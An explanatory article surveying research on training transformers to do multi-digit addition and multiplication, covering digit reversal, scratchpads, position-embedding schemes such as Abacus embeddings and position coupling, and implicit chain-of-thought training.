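# Training fixes that let transformers do multi-digit arithmetic

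## The arithmetic task and the order in which digits are written

Multi-digit arithmetic is a common test of what a transformer can learn from examples. Transformers are the neural networks behind large language models such as GPT-3. Arithmetic problems are easy to generate and mark, and researchers can compare what the network has learned with a known procedure. Small transformers, with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters), often fail to learn long addition or multiplication from problems and answers alone, but researchers have found several changes to the training that make the same networks succeed.

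A transformer reads and writes text as tokens, short pieces from a fixed list. In small arithmetic experiments, each digit or sign is usually one token. The network is trained by next-token prediction. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the true one more probable. To answer a problem, the network writes one token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again, so it cannot go back and correct a digit. It uses earlier tokens through attention. At each position, it computes weights over the tokens so far and takes a weighted average of the information stored there. A position embedding, a learned vector chosen by a position number, marks where each token is.

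In column addition, a column that sums to ten or more passes a carry to the column on its left. Carries are the only link between columns and cause most of the difficulty.

Exact-match accuracy is the share of problems in which every digit of the answer is right. Standard training uses only problems and final answers, with no intermediate steps. Test problems are in-distribution when their numbers have the same lengths as those in training, even if the particular numbers are new. Length generalization is the ability to solve problems with longer numbers than any in training. A network can score 100% on in-distribution problems and close to zero on problems one digit longer, so the two need separate tests.

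### Ones digit first

To solve 128+367=495, a network that writes the answer in the usual order has to begin with the 4. The hundreds digits sum to 4, but that is the right digit only if the tens don't produce a carry, which can depend on the ones digits. For example, 138+361=499 but 138+367=505, so changing a single ones digit can change the first digit of the answer.

In the reversed format, which puts the ones digit first, the answer to 128+367 is written as 594. The 5 comes from 8+7=15, which carries a 1. The 9 is 2+6+1, and the 4 is 1+3 with no carry. Each step needs two input digits and a carry of 0 or 1. The network never writes the carry down, but it can compute it from the previous column's input digits and the answer digit it has just written.

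*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states two lemmas about the order in which an algorithm writes the digits of a sum. An algorithm that writes the highest digit first needs every digit of both numbers before it can write anything. An algorithm that writes the lowest digit first can work with only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous one. The proof of the first lemma uses 999 plus a number that is all zeros except perhaps in one place. Adding 000 gives 0999, while adding 010 gives 1009, so an algorithm that had not read the tens digit would get the first digit of one answer wrong. The same argument works for any other place. The second lemma relies on the schoolbook method, in which a column with digits a and b gives the answer digit (a + b + carry) mod 10, and the next carry is 1 if a + b + carry is at least 10 and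 0 otherwise.

The lemma about highest-first order describes the worst case. A column passes on an incoming carry only when its own digits sum to exactly 9, which 10 of the 100 digit pairs do. A network that writes the highest digit first could therefore ignore the ones digits and still get the start of most three-digit sums right, although it needs the whole calculation to get every sum fully right.

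*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) provides some direct evidence of the extra work, from an experiment that changed only the digit order. With the ones digit first, the training signal at each position rewards exactly the information needed for that digit. With the ordinary order, probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations) could recover answer digits the network had not yet written from its third layer, with better-than-chance accuracy.

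### How much reversal helped

Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a small open-source version of the GPT design with six layers and about 10.6 million parameters, to add two numbers of up to three digits. They started from random parameters, without any earlier training on text or numbers. In the plain format, accuracy stalled slightly above 85% with 10,000 training examples. In the reversed format, which reverses the digits of the answer but not those of the inputs, the network went from being unable to add to adding almost perfectly as the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 examples.

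In that comparison, the reversed examples also had a dollar sign at each end as a delimiter, and the plain ones did not. The revised conference version, *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2024), tested the effect of this difference. Adding the delimiter to the plain format raised its accuracy from 88.17% to 97.76%, and padding every number with zeros to a fixed length did about as well. So at 10,000 examples most of the gap came from the missing delimiter. Digit order accounts for the last couple of points, and even with the delimiter, the network needed more plain examples than reversed ones to learn addition.

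The results by number length support the same conclusion. Without a delimiter, the plain network solved 97.0% of problems when both numbers had three digits, but only 61.2% when a two-digit number followed a three-digit one, and 38.6% when a one-digit number did. The reversed network scored at least 94% on every combination of lengths. Lee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few pairs of unequal length.

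Better evidence for the "local rule" account comes from a test that gave trained networks problems with the first two answer digits already filled in, both wrong, and checked the third digit they produced. The reversed network's digit was exactly right 81.26% of the time and never off by more than one, as expected from a network that adds the correct column and sometimes gets the carry wrong. The plain network's digit was exactly right 49.88% of the time. That digit was the ones digit, which depends on only two input digits, so the plain network had learned to rely on earlier answer digits it didn't need.

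The reversed format's advantage grew with length, because the plain format needed more and more examples for sums of up to 5, 7 and 10 digits, while the reversed format needed roughly the same number. These tests were all in-distribution. For multiplication of two-digit numbers, Lee and colleagues found reversal "not particularly effective". A middle digit of a product depends on several pairs of input digits, whichever end is written first.

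Reversal can also hurt accuracy when a model already knows the ordinary order. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) three versions of GPT-3 on 1,000 examples each. Davinci, the largest, reached 80.9% accuracy on addition with reversed examples and 34% with plain ones, but on subtraction it reached only 66.0% with reversed examples and 84.8% with plain ones. Curie, a smaller version, reached 6% on subtraction with reversed examples and 24.1% with plain ones. The proposed explanation is that the model has to unlearn the ordinary order first. That fits the subtraction results but leaves open why unlearning did not hurt addition. Similarly, the small networks learned four-digit addition in a given format fastest when they had already learned three-digit addition in that format.

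### Which digits the network learns first

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a NanoGPT of the same size on a million sums of four numbers, each between 0 and 999, and tracked the error in each answer digit separately. In both the plain and reversed formats, the network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, then the tens, and the ones digit last. If reversal works because each step is simple, one would expect the network to learn the ones digit first, since it needs no carry. The plain format also converged faster overall, which the earlier work would not lead one to expect.

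Their explanation depends on which correlations a partly trained network can use. A large hundreds digit in one of the inputs makes a large total more likely, so the first digit of the answer correlates with that input digit from the start. The ones digit of the answer doesn't correlate with any single input digit in this way, because knowing only one of the four ones digits leaves all ten answers equally likely. A correlation appears only once the carry out of the column is known. If nothing carries, the column sums to less than 10, so an input digit of 7 rules out every answer below 7. Zhao and colleagues measured these dependencies as mutual information (how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) and found that drops in the training error coincided with the network learning them one after another.

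They tested the idea by replacing the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The labels for the three lower digits were still correct, but the error on those digits stayed at about 90% in both formats, which is the level of random guessing. Random labels might have disrupted the training, so they also trained the reversed format with correct labels but no training signal for the thousands digit, and the model again failed to learn the lower digits.

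Learning also proceeded from the highest digit to the lowest in sums of two numbers, in networks with up to 100 million parameters, and in Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text. With two other ways of marking position, the network in the reversed format had still not learned the ones digit after more than two million training steps. When multiplying a long number by a single digit, the network instead learned the ones digit early and the remaining digits from highest to lowest.

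The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Lee and colleagues counted how many different examples a network needs when examples are scarce, and in that setting reversal clearly helps. Zhao and colleagues supplied a million examples and counted training steps, on sums of four numbers, where a carry can be as large as 3. The lemma guarantees that a simple rule exists for the reversed format, but not that training will find the parts of that rule in the order a person would.

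### Choosing the examples and writing out the steps

The choice of problems matters as well as their format. Among random pairs of numbers below 1,000, only about one in 10,000 consists of two one-digit numbers, and additions with one or two carries outnumber those with none or three. Lee and colleagues therefore used balanced sampling. Their standard set of 10,000 problems included all 100 one-digit additions, 900 with two-digit numbers and 9,000 with three-digit numbers, with about 2,500 problems for each number of carries from zero to three.

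Balancing the carries raised overall accuracy only slightly, because random sampling already reached 97.74% with zero-padded numbers. The gains were larger on rare problems, with accuracy rising from 94.98% to 98.22% on three-carry sums and from 96.20% to 99.70% on two-digit sums.

A larger change is to have the model write intermediate steps, called a scratchpad or chain of thought, before its answer. Lee and colleagues tried a simplified scratchpad and a detailed one. The simplified version gives each column's answer digit and carry. The detailed version also lists the digits still to add, spells out each column's sum and records the answer so far. Both work from the ones digit upward and then give the final answer in the ordinary order.

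| Format | What follows 128+367 | Tokens per example | Tokens the model writes | Examples needed for 100% | Tokens in that training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | 13 | 5 | never reached | – |
| Reversed | 594 | 15 | 6 | over 4,000 | over 60,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 5 carry 1, 9 carry 0, 4 carry 0, then 495 | 64 | 41 | 2,000 | 128,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | every column's sum in full, then 495 | 281 | 258 | 1,000 | 281,000 |

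More detailed formats need fewer training examples but more text. Of the formats that work, the reversed format needs the fewest training tokens. It also takes only 6 tokens per answer in use, while the scratchpads take 41 or 258. These longer outputs are a reason to look for ways to remove the written steps once the model has learned from them.

A scratchpad gives the network more tokens, and so more computation, before it has to answer, but the content of the steps also affects how quickly the network learns. When Lee and colleagues replaced the detailed steps with "#" signs or random characters, learning became slower. With random digits or carries in the simplified scratchpad but a correct final answer, the network still reached full accuracy, though it needed more examples.

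The design of the scratchpad steps also affects accuracy. In one scratchpad for subtraction, the model subtracted column by column and corrected a negative result at the end, with 100% accuracy. In another, it first compared the two numbers and swapped them if the second was larger, as a person would. Accuracy was then 89.9%, below the 99.6% for the reversed format without a scratchpad. Most of the errors with the second scratchpad came from the comparison, which depends on many digits at once.

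### Numbers the network has never seen

The sudden jump from failure to success has a parallel in a known mathematical problem, that of filling in a table's missing cells from the known ones. In an addition table, the cell in row i and column j holds i + j. The table has rank 2, meaning that every row is a weighted mix of the same two rows (a row of ones, and the row 1, 2, 3 and so on). This structure lets known cells determine missing ones. For example, 3+5=8, 3+9=12 and 7+5=12 give 7+9 as 12+12−8=16, without adding 7 and 9 directly. In a table with n rows and n columns, the number of known cells needed to recover the rest is roughly proportional to n, and recovery fails abruptly below that number.

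Lee and colleagues gave the same random cells of a 100-by-100 table to a matrix-completion algorithm and to NanoGPT. Both became almost flawless when given about 1,500 of the 10,000 cells. Taken alone, this similarity would suggest that the network may just be filling in a table.

An experiment that withheld numbers from training rules out that view. If 347 never occurs in training, its row and column in the table are empty, and no completion method can recover them. Lee and colleagues withheld 500 of the 1,000 possible numbers. On problems containing a withheld number, the reversed network scored 100.0% and the plain one 94.39%, no worse than on problems in general. The network processes 347 as three digits, each of which appeared in the same place in other training numbers.

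The reversed network also works, though less well, when a digit is missing from one place in the training data. After training without any 5 in the ones place, it correctly solved 90.32% of the problems with a 5 there, so it applied some of what it had learned about 5 in other places. Results varied considerably between runs, and the 2023 preprint gives 66% for the same test.

These networks failed to add numbers of lengths missing from their training data. Lee and colleagues removed all two-digit numbers from the training set and trained a network in the reversed format on only one- and three-digit numbers. It learned to add numbers of those lengths but could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers. After training on plain sums of one to seven digits, the network failed at eight digits. A network that had learned to add ten-digit binary numbers failed at eleven digits.

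A network that could already add numbers of one length could learn to add numbers one digit longer with further training. This took between 1,000 and 5,000 examples in the reversed and scratchpad formats, while the plain format needed an increasing number with each added digit. When trained further on only four-digit addition, a network using the plain format lost its ability to add shorter numbers, while one using the detailed scratchpad kept it.

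The detailed scratchpad also shows where a longer sum goes wrong. Lee and colleagues gave 8465+3541 to a network trained on numbers of up to three digits. In its first two lines, it copied the numbers as 846 and 351 and recorded each as having three digits. It then answered 1197, the correct sum of those shortened numbers. When they supplied every intermediate step, it still wrote the final answer as 1206 instead of 12006. The network added the columns correctly but failed to track which digits it was processing. Changes to the position embeddings are meant to fix this fault.

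## Marking which digits line up

To add a column of digits, a network first has to find them. Ordinary position numbers make this hard because they count tokens from the start of the whole sequence. With every number reversed, 28+67=95 becomes 82+76=59, and the ones digits are at positions 1, 4 and 7. In 821+763=594 they are at positions 1, 5 and 9. When both inputs have n digits, the k-th digits are at positions k, k+n+1 and k+2n+2, so the gap between matching digits grows with n. Numbers longer than any in training therefore produce gaps that didn't occur in training, and positions with untrained embeddings. Some encodings record the distance between two tokens instead, but for matching digits that distance also grows with n.

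*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) splits addition into two steps, finding the right digits and adding them with the carry. The adding has few possible cases, so training can cover all of them. Finding the digits is harder. Networks trained on sums of up to 10 digits and tested on 11 digits often added digits next to the correct ones. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote the problems so that matching digits were side by side, the mistakes moved to neighbouring places in the answer. In longer sums, errors were about as common without a carry as with one, so carrying does not seem to be the main obstacle.

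### Index hints

An index hint is a letter placed before a digit to mark its column. With hints, 42+39=81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. The network writes "b" before the ones digit of the answer, and it can then find the earlier b's and read the digits after them. In training, the letters are a random consecutive run from an ordered list of 102 symbols, so even short sums give the network practice with symbols that long sums need.

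Zhou and colleagues combined index hints, an idea from 2023, with the reversed format and FIRE, a position encoding that adjusts attention using a learned function of the distance between tokens. They also drew position numbers at random from a wider range than the tests needed. A network with 25 million parameters, trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits, scored above 98% on 100-digit sums. Without the hints, none of the four position encodings they compared worked beyond the training lengths. Training on sums of up to 10 digits gave no length generalization, while training on up to 20 digits extended to 25-digit sums and training on up to 30 digits extended to 45-digit sums.

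The 98% figure comes from the best of ten runs that differed only in their random starting parameters. All ten solved sums of the trained lengths perfectly, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the training examples could also make a large difference. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports results ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on the trained lengths predicted which networks would handle longer numbers.

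Hints also double the length of the text. Because attention compares every token with every earlier one, this can quadruple training time and memory, as Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position Coupling*. The network has to predict the letters as well as the digits. When Cho and colleagues used index hints without FIRE and trained networks on up to 30 digits, the networks could handle at most 50 digits and failed completely at 70 or more.

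### Abacus embeddings

McLeish and colleagues marked the columns in the position embedding instead of the text, so the text stays the same length. Their Abacus embeddings restart the position count at each number. In 821+763=594, which is 128+367=495 with each number's digits reversed, the digits of each number get positions 1, 2 and 3, and the signs get 0. All the ones digits share one learned vector, and all the tens digits share another.

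In training, the count starts at a random value from 1 to 100, which is the same for every number in a batch. The digits of 321 might get positions 57, 58 and 59. If the count always started at 1, training on 20-digit numbers would leave the vectors for positions above 20 untrained. In testing, the count always starts at 1.

To test whether the embeddings help with alignment itself, McLeish and colleagues used a task with no arithmetic. The network received two strings of zeros, with a single 1 in one of them, and had to output a string the length of the longer input, with the 1 in the same place. After training on strings of up to 20 symbols, networks with Abacus embeddings handled longer strings than networks with FIRE or no position embeddings did.

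For addition, each network trained for one day on one GPU, using 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, with every pair of lengths equally common. The tests covered all pairs of lengths up to 100 digits, and the reported scores are means of three runs. On problems longer than those in training, a standard 16-layer transformer with Abacus embeddings scored 92.9%.

Two changes to the architecture raised this to 99.1%. Input injection adds the embedded problem to the input of every layer, so later layers have direct access to the original digits. It can halve the errors on its own. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next, which suits a procedure that repeats one step. The best version ran a block of eight layers twice, which gave it the depth of a 16-layer network with 64 million parameters instead of 122 million.

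Five looped networks of this kind, also trained on up to 20 digits, scored 95% or more on 120-digit sums, six times the longest training length. The result did not depend on selecting the best run.

### Position coupling

Cho and colleagues developed nearly the same idea independently. Position coupling gives digits of equal significance the same position number, whichever number they belong to. Their format pads the inputs and the answer with zeros and reverses only the answer, so 653+49=702 becomes 653+049=2070. If the count happens to start at 6, the tokens get these positions:

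| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The three ones digits (3, 9 and 2) have position 8, the tens digits 7 and the hundreds digits 6. The final 0 of the answer is a thousands digit with no matching digit in the inputs, so it has the next number down, 5. The "+" and "=" signs have position 9 because they are next to a digit with position 8.

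Suppose the network has written the ones digit, 2, and the tens digit, 0, and must now write the hundreds digit, 7. That digit depends on the two hundreds digits being added, 6 and 0, and the carry from the tens. The tens digits being added, 5 and 4, sum to 9, so they produce a carry only if one comes in from the ones. The answer's tens digit is 0, so a carry must have come in from the ones and another must go out to the hundreds, giving 6+0+1=7. In a trained one-layer network, Cho and colleagues found one attention pattern that picks out the two digits to add and another that picks out the three digits of the previous column that determine the carry.

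They trained single-layer networks and counted a length as solved if the median accuracy over eight runs was above 95%. Networks trained on 1–10 digits solved sums of up to 70 digits, those trained on 1–20 reached 135, and those trained on 1–30 reached 200, the longest they had set the networks up to handle. These results are slightly inflated because they kept the version from each run that did best on a validation set of 200-digit sums, so long problems influenced the choice of network, though not its training.

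Networks with two to five layers did about as well, but six-layer networks did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper networks more easily learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths. The best six-layer runs were still near-perfect at 200 digits.

They also proved that, with coupled positions, a one-layer transformer with two attention heads (separate sets of attention weights) can add any two numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the length of the vector that represents each token and is at least 21. For d = 57, the limit is 2^20 − 2, or more than a million digits. They specified the parameters explicitly but did not prove that training would find them, although the trained network's attention patterns closely resemble those in the proof.

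A one-layer transformer without position information cannot solve the task. It gives the same first answer token however the tokens before the "=" are ordered, so 12+34 and 31+24 get the same first token even though their sums are 46 and 55. Cho and colleagues calculated that such a network could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

### How the methods compare

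| | Index hints with FIRE | Abacus embeddings | Position coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column mark | extra letter before each digit | position number | position number |
| Numbers reversed | all | all | answer only |
| Inputs padded to equal length | inputs already equal | no | yes |
| Longest training numbers | 40 digits | 20 digits | 30 digits |
| Longest numbers solved | 100 digits | 120 digits | 200 digits |
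| Basis of the result | best of ten runs | five runs, all 95% or more | median of eight runs above 95% |

A strict ranking would be unreliable because of the last row and because the networks differ in size and training. Padding matters most for small networks. With position coupling, one-layer networks came close to perfect length generalization only with zero-padding and at least the answer reversed, while six-layer networks depended less on these aids.

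Neither Abacus embeddings nor position coupling can make use of a position number in testing that never occurred in training. With 20-digit inputs and starting values up to 100, Abacus training reaches position 119 for the inputs, close to the 120 digits the networks could handle. Raising the largest starting value lets the networks handle longer numbers, but the highest positions come up rarely and stay poorly trained. Networks trained on 40-digit numbers with starting values up to 175 struggled with the last input position, 214. Position coupling is also limited by its highest position number, which is why training on 40 digits did no better than training on 30 in the 200-digit test. With a higher maximum and training on up to 160 digits, it reached 500 digits.

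### Alignment supplied by the designer

In all these methods, a person decides which digits belong together. The network still has to learn to use the marks, add the digits and handle carries, but it doesn't have to discover that the digits line up in columns. *Position as Probability* (2025) therefore classes Abacus embeddings as generalized index hints that lack a learned notion of distance. High accuracy at 100 digits is good evidence that a transformer can learn column addition when it is given the columns, but weak evidence that it can work out the whole method from examples.

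People can add numbers of any length because they know the principle of the task. Cho and colleagues deliberately built the task's known structure into a transformer to see whether it would gain the same ability. They leave tasks with hidden structure to later work. McLeish and colleagues make a more practical case. A program can find the numbers in a text and assign their positions with little computation, and Abacus embeddings also improved length generalization when combined with FIRE or with rotary embeddings, the kind most open language models use. However, they did not test these combinations on ordinary language.

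Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, object that such task-specific changes fit poorly with how developers train large language models. They trained a standard transformer with no position embeddings on two million reversed sums of up to 16 digits. They then had it answer 50,000 sums one digit longer and trained it further on those answers. By repeating this, they reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits.

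This method removes the column marks, but it is not length generalization in the strict sense, because the final network has trained on the longer sums. The network was never given the correct answers to them, so it had to get almost all the sums of each new length right before moving on. For multiplication, errors built up and the method failed until Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues filtered the network's answers, for example by majority vote.

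Digits are much easier to line up when the numbers are always the same length. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the self-improvement paper, runs a contest for the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It began when he gave the task to two AI coding assistants, which produced networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and the smallest with parameters set by hand had 10, and both scored 100%.

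Papailiopoulos lists three abilities that addition requires: aligning digits, adding them, and passing on carries. When problems are padded to a fixed length, though, matching digits are always the same distance apart, and the contest does not count fixed position encodings towards an entry's size. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest with zero-padded numbers, in which fixed parameters do count. Neither contest tests longer numbers, so the results show how small a network can be and still add, but not whether such networks generalize to longer numbers.

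### Multiplication

Column marks help less in multiplication. A partial product is the product of one digit of the first number and one digit of the second, and each answer digit depends on all the partial products in its column plus a carry. A column contains at most two partial products when the second number has two digits, but the middle column contains n when both numbers have n digits, so the work for a single answer digit grows with the length of the numbers.

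Position coupling alone can handle multiplication by a two-digit number. Cho and colleagues trained networks on first numbers of up to 40 digits, and the networks worked for up to 90 digits. One-layer networks failed even on the training problems, but two layers were enough, and a second theorem shows how to construct a two-layer network for this task.

Abacus embeddings gave near-perfect in-distribution accuracy on multiplication when both numbers had up to 15 digits. The model was a looped transformer trained on eight GPUs for a day, eight times the compute allowed for addition. McLeish and colleagues list multiplication among the tasks where they show length generalization, but they describe high accuracy only in-distribution, and Cho and colleagues call the results on longer numbers poor.

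*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) added written steps so that both numbers could be made longer at once. For 37×925, the network first multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, starting with the ones, to get 185, 74 and 333. It then adds these up with the proper shifts, writing the running totals 185, 925 and 34225. All the numbers in the steps are reversed and padded. With these steps, each new digit depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens, however long the inputs are.

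Every token also gets three position numbers. One links the digits of 37 to the digits of each product, another links each product to the digit of 925 that it came from, and the third marks the columns of the final addition. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits each, the networks multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. Networks that used the same written steps but had either FIRE position embeddings or none had some success up to about 12 by 12 digits. Without written steps, no version learned to multiply numbers of all the lengths it was trained on.

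The same combination helped networks add many numbers. After training on up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits, they could add 30 numbers of 30 digits, and the best design had a median accuracy of at least 90% at every size tested. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row. Cho and colleagues concede that their choice of steps and position numbers "heavily relies on intuition" and works only for tasks whose structure is clear.

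Other architectures have handled much longer numbers with written steps. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba, a state-space model that reads a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory, on complete worked examples. The model had a tool with pointers that it could move one token at a time to read a digit. After training on 5-digit addition, it added 1,000-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. In multiplication, it had the same accuracy when the first number grew from 10 digits in training to 1,000. The second number stayed at one or two digits, so this does not extend the 20-by-15 result for both numbers.

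Moving a pointer by one place is the same action in a short number and a long one, so Mamba needs no position numbers for the columns. But the tool did not solve the problem for transformers. With the same worked examples, the transformer Pythia got 79% of problems right when multiplying a 20-digit number by a one-digit number, and 12% when multiplying a 14-digit number by a two-digit number. Its accuracy was 5% or lower at the longer lengths tested.

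Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, did extend both numbers beyond their training lengths. They trained a small network that moves around a grid, reading and writing one cell at a time, to imitate a hand-written program. From 10,000 worked multiplications of numbers with up to 5 digits, it learned to multiply two 180-digit numbers. From 225 additions of numbers with up to 3 digits, it learned to add 2,450-digit numbers. They found no errors before they ran out of GPU memory, although they tested only about a hundred problems at each length. Here too the designers supplied much of the solution, including every move of the program and a network memory sized to match it.

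Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the distance between matching digits comes from writing the problem as a line rather than from multiplication itself. Wei placed the partial products of two binary numbers on a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. By repeating that rule, it multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error in the tests.

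Wei regards position coupling as a partial version of the same correction. Transformers given the same grid learned to predict a single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to repeat it on numbers longer than those in training. Wei attributes this failure to attention spreading its weights over all the cells, so that a pattern learned on a small grid changes when the grid grows.

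## Training a model to multiply without writing the steps

As with addition, written steps make long multiplication easier to learn but slow down each answer. For 9×9 multiplication (two nine-digit numbers), a full chain of thought takes 246 tokens, while the answer takes only 19. Yuntian Deng and co-authors have developed ways to train a model on the steps so that it can later answer without writing them.

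During training, written steps let the algorithm correct the model on every intermediate digit as well as on the answer. When the model is in use, they serve as working memory, because it can write down a result and read it back later through attention. A transformer can also keep results without writing them down. At every position, each layer computes a vector called a hidden state, which the next layer and later positions can use. Deng's idea, called implicit chain of thought (ICoT), is to keep the written steps for training but have the model use its hidden states as working memory instead.

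### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, first did this with three networks. The first network, the teacher, learned to multiply by writing out the steps. Its hidden states form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token of the steps. They took one vector from each layer along the diagonal, from the first layer at the first token to the last layer near the end of the steps. A second network, the student, learned to produce the answer from the problem and these vectors. A third, the emulator, learned to predict the vectors from the problem alone, so the teacher was no longer needed. Deng and colleagues then joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on answers.

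The diagonal matters because it follows the calculation as it unfolds. Vectors from the diagonal gave 100% accuracy on 4×4 multiplication validation problems. Vectors from the first column, where the teacher has not yet written any steps, gave 29.9%, about the same as standard training.

With this method, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, reached 96% on 5×5 multiplication, compared with 2% under standard training. GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, did no better under standard training, scoring 1%. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, reached 97% on 4×4 but only 10% on 5×5. Deng and colleagues suggested that it might have too few layers for the calculation, but their next method got the same network to 95%.

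### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) uses only one network. Its method, stepwise internalization, first trains the network to write every step, then deletes the steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time while training continues.

Take 12×34. Long multiplication splits it into 12×4=48 and 12×30=360, which add up to 408. In the reversed format, the problem is 2 1 × 4 3, the steps are 8 4 + 0 6 3 and the answer is 8 0 4. Training then goes through these stages:

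| Stage | Steps still in the example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

By stage 3 the model no longer writes 48, but the correct answer still depends on it, so the model has to compute the equivalent internally. Each stage adds only a little to this internal computation. The examples at stage 6 are identical to those of standard training, but the model begins that stage with parameters learned in the earlier ones. A solution without written steps therefore exists for this network, but standard training fails to find it.

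With longer numbers, the chain also includes the running total. For 917×412, it contains 1834 and 9170, their sum of 11004, and then 366800.

In symbols, let x be the problem, z₁ to zₘ the tokens of the steps, and y the answer. Training starts by minimizing

−log P(y, z₁, …, zₘ | x),

which is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct steps and answer. After the first s tokens have gone, the loss becomes

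−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x).

Once s reaches m, only −log P(y | x) is left, which is the loss of standard training.

After t parameter updates, the number of deleted tokens is s(t) = ⌊8t/T⌋, where T is the number of updates in an epoch, one pass through the training data. At 8 tokens per epoch, deleting a 246-token chain takes 246/8 = 30.75, or about 31 epochs. With 808,000 training problems and 32 problems per update, that is roughly 776,000 updates, or 3,200 for each deleted token.

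In Deng and colleagues' token counts, the chain grows quadratically with the number of digits, although they describe the growth as exponential. The counts for n×n multiplication fit 3n² + n − 6 exactly. By this formula, an 11×11 chain has 368 tokens and takes 46 epochs to delete.

Every deletion changes the loss abruptly, which can make training collapse. AdamW, the algorithm that updates the parameters, scales its updates using a record of recent gradients (the directions and sizes of earlier corrections). As one of two remedies, Deng and colleagues reset this record at each deletion, because it is misleading once the loss has changed.

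The other remedy, removal smoothing, occasionally deletes more tokens than the schedule requires. The number of extra tokens, o, is random, with probability proportional to exp(−4o). About 98% of the time, o is zero, and in the other 2% the model gets some early practice at the next stage.

### Results on multiplication

Deng and colleagues started from GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model already trained on ordinary text. They tested each length on 1,000 problems. The percentages are exact-match accuracy.

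| | 4×4 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the full chain | 46 | 74 | 148 | 246 |
| Epochs needed to delete it | 5.75 | 9.25 | 18.5 | 30.75 |
| Standard training | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher, emulator and student | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| Stepwise internalization | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowdown from writing the steps | 6 times | 7 times | 8 times | 11 times |

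Stepwise internalization is at most five percentage points less accurate than writing out the steps, and it answers as fast as a model trained the standard way. The 2023 method was about 30% slower than the standard model because it also had to run the emulator. Stepwise internalization was more accurate at nine digits than at five or seven, which suggests that chance differences between training runs matter as much as length over this range.

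The drawback is that nobody can read the model's intermediate steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) had to reverse-engineer a model trained with ICoT to find out how it multiplies.

### Where the training breaks down

Training is fragile even when it succeeds. In the 7×7 run, accuracy fell to zero before recovering. Deng and colleagues repeated this run, changing one part of the method at a time, and none of the altered versions recovered fully. Accuracy dropped to zero and stayed there after about 50 deleted tokens without removal smoothing, and after around 100 without the optimizer reset. When they deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8, the model could not adapt fast enough.

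Deleting the steps from the last token backward also did much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that this leaves too little room for the hidden calculation. The last steps depend on all the earlier ones, and the model has to replace them in the few positions between the remaining steps and the answer. Deleting from the first token onward lets the model spread the work over all the positions of the problem.

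Success also depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Two 9×9 runs, both with 8 tokens removed per epoch, differed only in their seed. One learned the task, and the other failed once all the steps were gone. The 99% in the table therefore describes a successful run, and someone repeating the procedure may need several attempts. The seed's effect also makes the 7×7 comparisons weaker evidence, since they show only one curve for each version, though the failures fit the reasons for including each part.

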